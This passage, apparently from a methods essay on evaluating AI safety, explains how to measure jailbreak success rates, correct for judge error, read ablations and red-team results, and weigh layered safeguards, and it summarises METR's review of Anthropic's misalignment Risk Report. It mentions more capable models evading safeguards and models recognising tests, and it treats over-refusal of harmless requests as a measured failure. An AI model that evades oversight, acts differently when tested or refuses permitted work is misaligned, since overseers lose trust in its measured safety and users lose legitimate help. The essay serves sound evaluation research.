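A small mistake about the judge can change the conclusion. If the judge in the example clears 97% of safe answers, the corrected ASR is 5.7%, but if it clears 92%, the corrected ASR is zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that such mistakes change the corrected rate more as the formula's denominator shrinks. That denominator is Youden's J, which the 18-model study applied to refusals and called safety calibration. A one-point error in specificity moves a low corrected rate by about 1.1 points when J is 0.85 and by more than three points when J is 0.3. At very low rates, it is safer to have a person read every flagged answer. For instance, a monitor that wrongly flagged one harmless task in a thousand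 would produce about 54 false flags on 54,218 tasks.

An ablation is partly protected against judge errors. If the judge makes the same errors on both versions of a system, the false alarms cancel out, and the observed difference equals the true difference multiplied by J. An observed difference of 4 points would then correspond to a true difference of 4.7.

A judge can distort the comparison between two versions if its error rates differ between them, even when its overall accuracy is the same for both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50% and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. The judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its safe ones, which gives a measured ASR of 46%. For the second system, those rates are 90% and 30%, which gives a measured ASR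 of 60%.

Deliberation could easily cause a difference of this kind, because it changes how a model writes as well as what it decides. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a distinctive safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error they rarely made with other models. They also cite work in which measured ASRs fell as outputs grew longer, possibly because the judge's errors depend on length. Testers who compare a system with and without deliberation should label a sample of answers from both versions.

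Published checks of judges don't always include the figures needed to correct for judge error. *When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* compared the verdicts of three judges with reference labels. When all three agreed, which was 69–74% of the time, they scored 0.94 on F1, which combines the share of refusals a judge finds with the share of its refusal verdicts that are right. When they disagreed, the estimated score was about 0.82. Specificity can't be calculated from F1 alone, so a reader can't use these scores to correct the study's rates. The reference labels also came from a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, and one of the researchers verified only 50 of them. But leaving out the disputed answers changed no model's calibration by more than 0.042, so judge error is unlikely to explain the large gaps in that study.

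Sometimes the judge is accurate but the prompts are flawed. In Chu and colleagues' comparison of jailbreaks, models complied with 31% to 52% of the 160 "harmful" prompts without any attack. One of those prompts asked for advice on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A model that reasoned correctly about the policy would answer the acceptable ones, and the test would count each answer as a successful attack.

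### What failed attacks can support

One confirmed success refutes the claim that no attack works, but no number of failed attacks can prove it, because the next attacker may try something new. This is why Chouldechova and colleagues say most of their criticism doesn't apply to red-teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour. Someone can show that a jailbreak works without testing a representative sample of prompts.

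A person should confirm at least one apparent success before anyone announces that the system is broken, because the judge in the earlier illustration would wrongly count about 50 of 1,000 attacks on a perfectly robust system as successes. A single success doesn't show how often attacks succeed, and a layer that fails once in 10,000 attempts may still be well worth having.

Failed attacks show that particular attackers, with a particular amount of effort, did not break the system. How strongly this suggests that the system has no serious weakness depends on how likely those attackers were to find one. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of having a serious weakness, and ten testers working independently all fail to find one. If each had a 10% chance of finding an existing weakness, all ten would miss it 35% of the time, and the probability that the weakness exists falls from 50% to 26%. If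 each had a 1% chance, the probability falls only to 47%.

The rule of three bounds the success rate only for attempts drawn from the same source as the 300 that failed, so it doesn't apply to a more skilled attacker.

Testers can check their own ability by attacking a system with a known weakness, much as a laboratory runs a sample that should test positive. An ablation already provides such a system. If the attackers often succeed once the deliberative layer is removed, their failure against the complete system is some evidence that the layer stopped them. If they fail against both versions, most likely the attackers were weak or something other than the layer stopped them.

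A claim that fits the evidence will therefore be narrow. Failed attacks can support a claim such as "Ten experienced testers with eight hours each, who controlled only the user's message, found no way to get help with this list of 50 requests." FAR.AI's estimates of what a universal jailbreak costs are limited in the same way.

### Which protection gets the credit

A low rate of harm may have little to do with the safety layer that a test was meant to assess. For example, in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic uses several separate claims to argue that any harm a model causes on its own initiative is unlikely to be catastrophic. One is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. A third is that, if such misalignment did exist, the company's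 safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

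Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing.

The source of the low risk matters because capability changes with every new model. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that a model attempts something seriously harmful in 10% of the situations that tempt it, is able to carry out 1% of those attempts, and gets half of the ones it can carry out past the safeguards. The chance of harm in such a situation is

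0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.05%

If the next model can carry out 50% of its attempts and nothing else changes, the chance rises to 2.5%, fifty times as high, even though the safeguards are as good as before. In practice the safeguards may well do worse, since a more capable model could also be better at evading them. Someone who took the original 0.05% as proof of good safeguards would have expected the next model to be equally safe.

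A finding of low risk that depends on a model's weak capabilities should state where it stops applying, as Anthropic has attempted to do. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) reports that the company judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low but not negligible, and extended that judgement to future models only within a specified scope.

When several layers all try to stop attacks by users, testing each layer separately doesn't show how much protection they provide together. Suppose a filter, a deliberating model and a monitor each stop 90% of attacks when tested alone. Together they let through 0.1% of attacks if their failures are independent, but 10% if the same attacks get past all three. Testers have to attack the combined system to measure its total protection, and then remove layers, singly and together, to find out which layers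 provide it.

### Reading ablation and red-teaming together

The table combines the two kinds of test. The ASRs are illustrative, and each pair assumes a large enough sample, the same requests and judge, and attackers who put equal effort into both versions.

| ASR with the layer (%) | ASR without it (%) | What the pair suggests | What to test next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | The layer stops most of these attacks. | Stronger attackers, and attacks aimed at the layer itself |
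| 2 | 3 | Another protection stops the attacks, or the attackers are weak. | The system without its other protections, or with harder attacks |
| 5 | 1 | The layer adds a weakness that the other protections mostly cover. | More attempts, since both counts are low |
| 45 | 80 | The layer helps, but attackers often get past it. | Where in the trace or answer the layer fails |
| 45 | 46 | The layer does little against these attacks. | Whether it ran at all, and whether it recognised the harm |
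| 45 | 20 | The layer makes the system easier to attack. | Whether the attacks exploit the reasoning or would work on any long answer |

Earlier results fit two of these patterns. Thinking protected GPT-OSS-120B when Li and colleagues controlled the opening of its replies, but made little difference to Qwen3-32B in a test by Chen, Yang and colleagues.

Even the most favourable pair can mislead without a test on harmless requests. Suppose the layer that cuts the ASR from 40% to 2% also raises the over-refusal rate from 5% to 43%. If the model refuses every harmful request that doesn't succeed, it now refuses 38 more of every hundred harmful requests and 38 more of every hundred harmless ones. Its safety calibration stays at 0.55, so the layer has made the model stricter but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. A developer might still want the layer for requests about biological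 weapons, where one harmful answer can matter more than many needless refusals, but probably not for a general assistant.

Low rates also deserve less trust if the layer makes the model more likely to recognise a test.

### What a report has to state

Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often define their ASR ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the code they release. Other researchers can seldom repair this later unless the original team kept detailed records. For a reader to interpret a result on a deliberative layer, the report needs to give:

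- the claim under test, with the kinds of harm and the kinds of attacker it covers
- the model version, the system prompt, the thinking setting and length limit, the level of randomness, and the filters that were active
- what the researchers removed for the comparison, whether they switched it off or retrained the model without it, and which protections remained
- what the attackers could see and control, how much time or money they had, and whether they adapted their attacks to each version separately
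- where the harmful requests came from, and who checked that complying with them would do harm
- what counted as one try, how many tries each request received, and whether a single success was enough
- the judge's criteria, its sensitivity and specificity on each version, the number of human labels behind those figures, and how the researchers counted blocked, empty and unfinished responses
- the number of attempts and successes as well as the percentages, with confidence intervals, the number of distinct attacks, and the outcome for each prompt on each version
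- the over-refusal rate on harmless requests under the same settings
- how often the model showed signs of recognising the test
- what evidence any outside reviewers saw, and whether the developer could block or edit their conclusions
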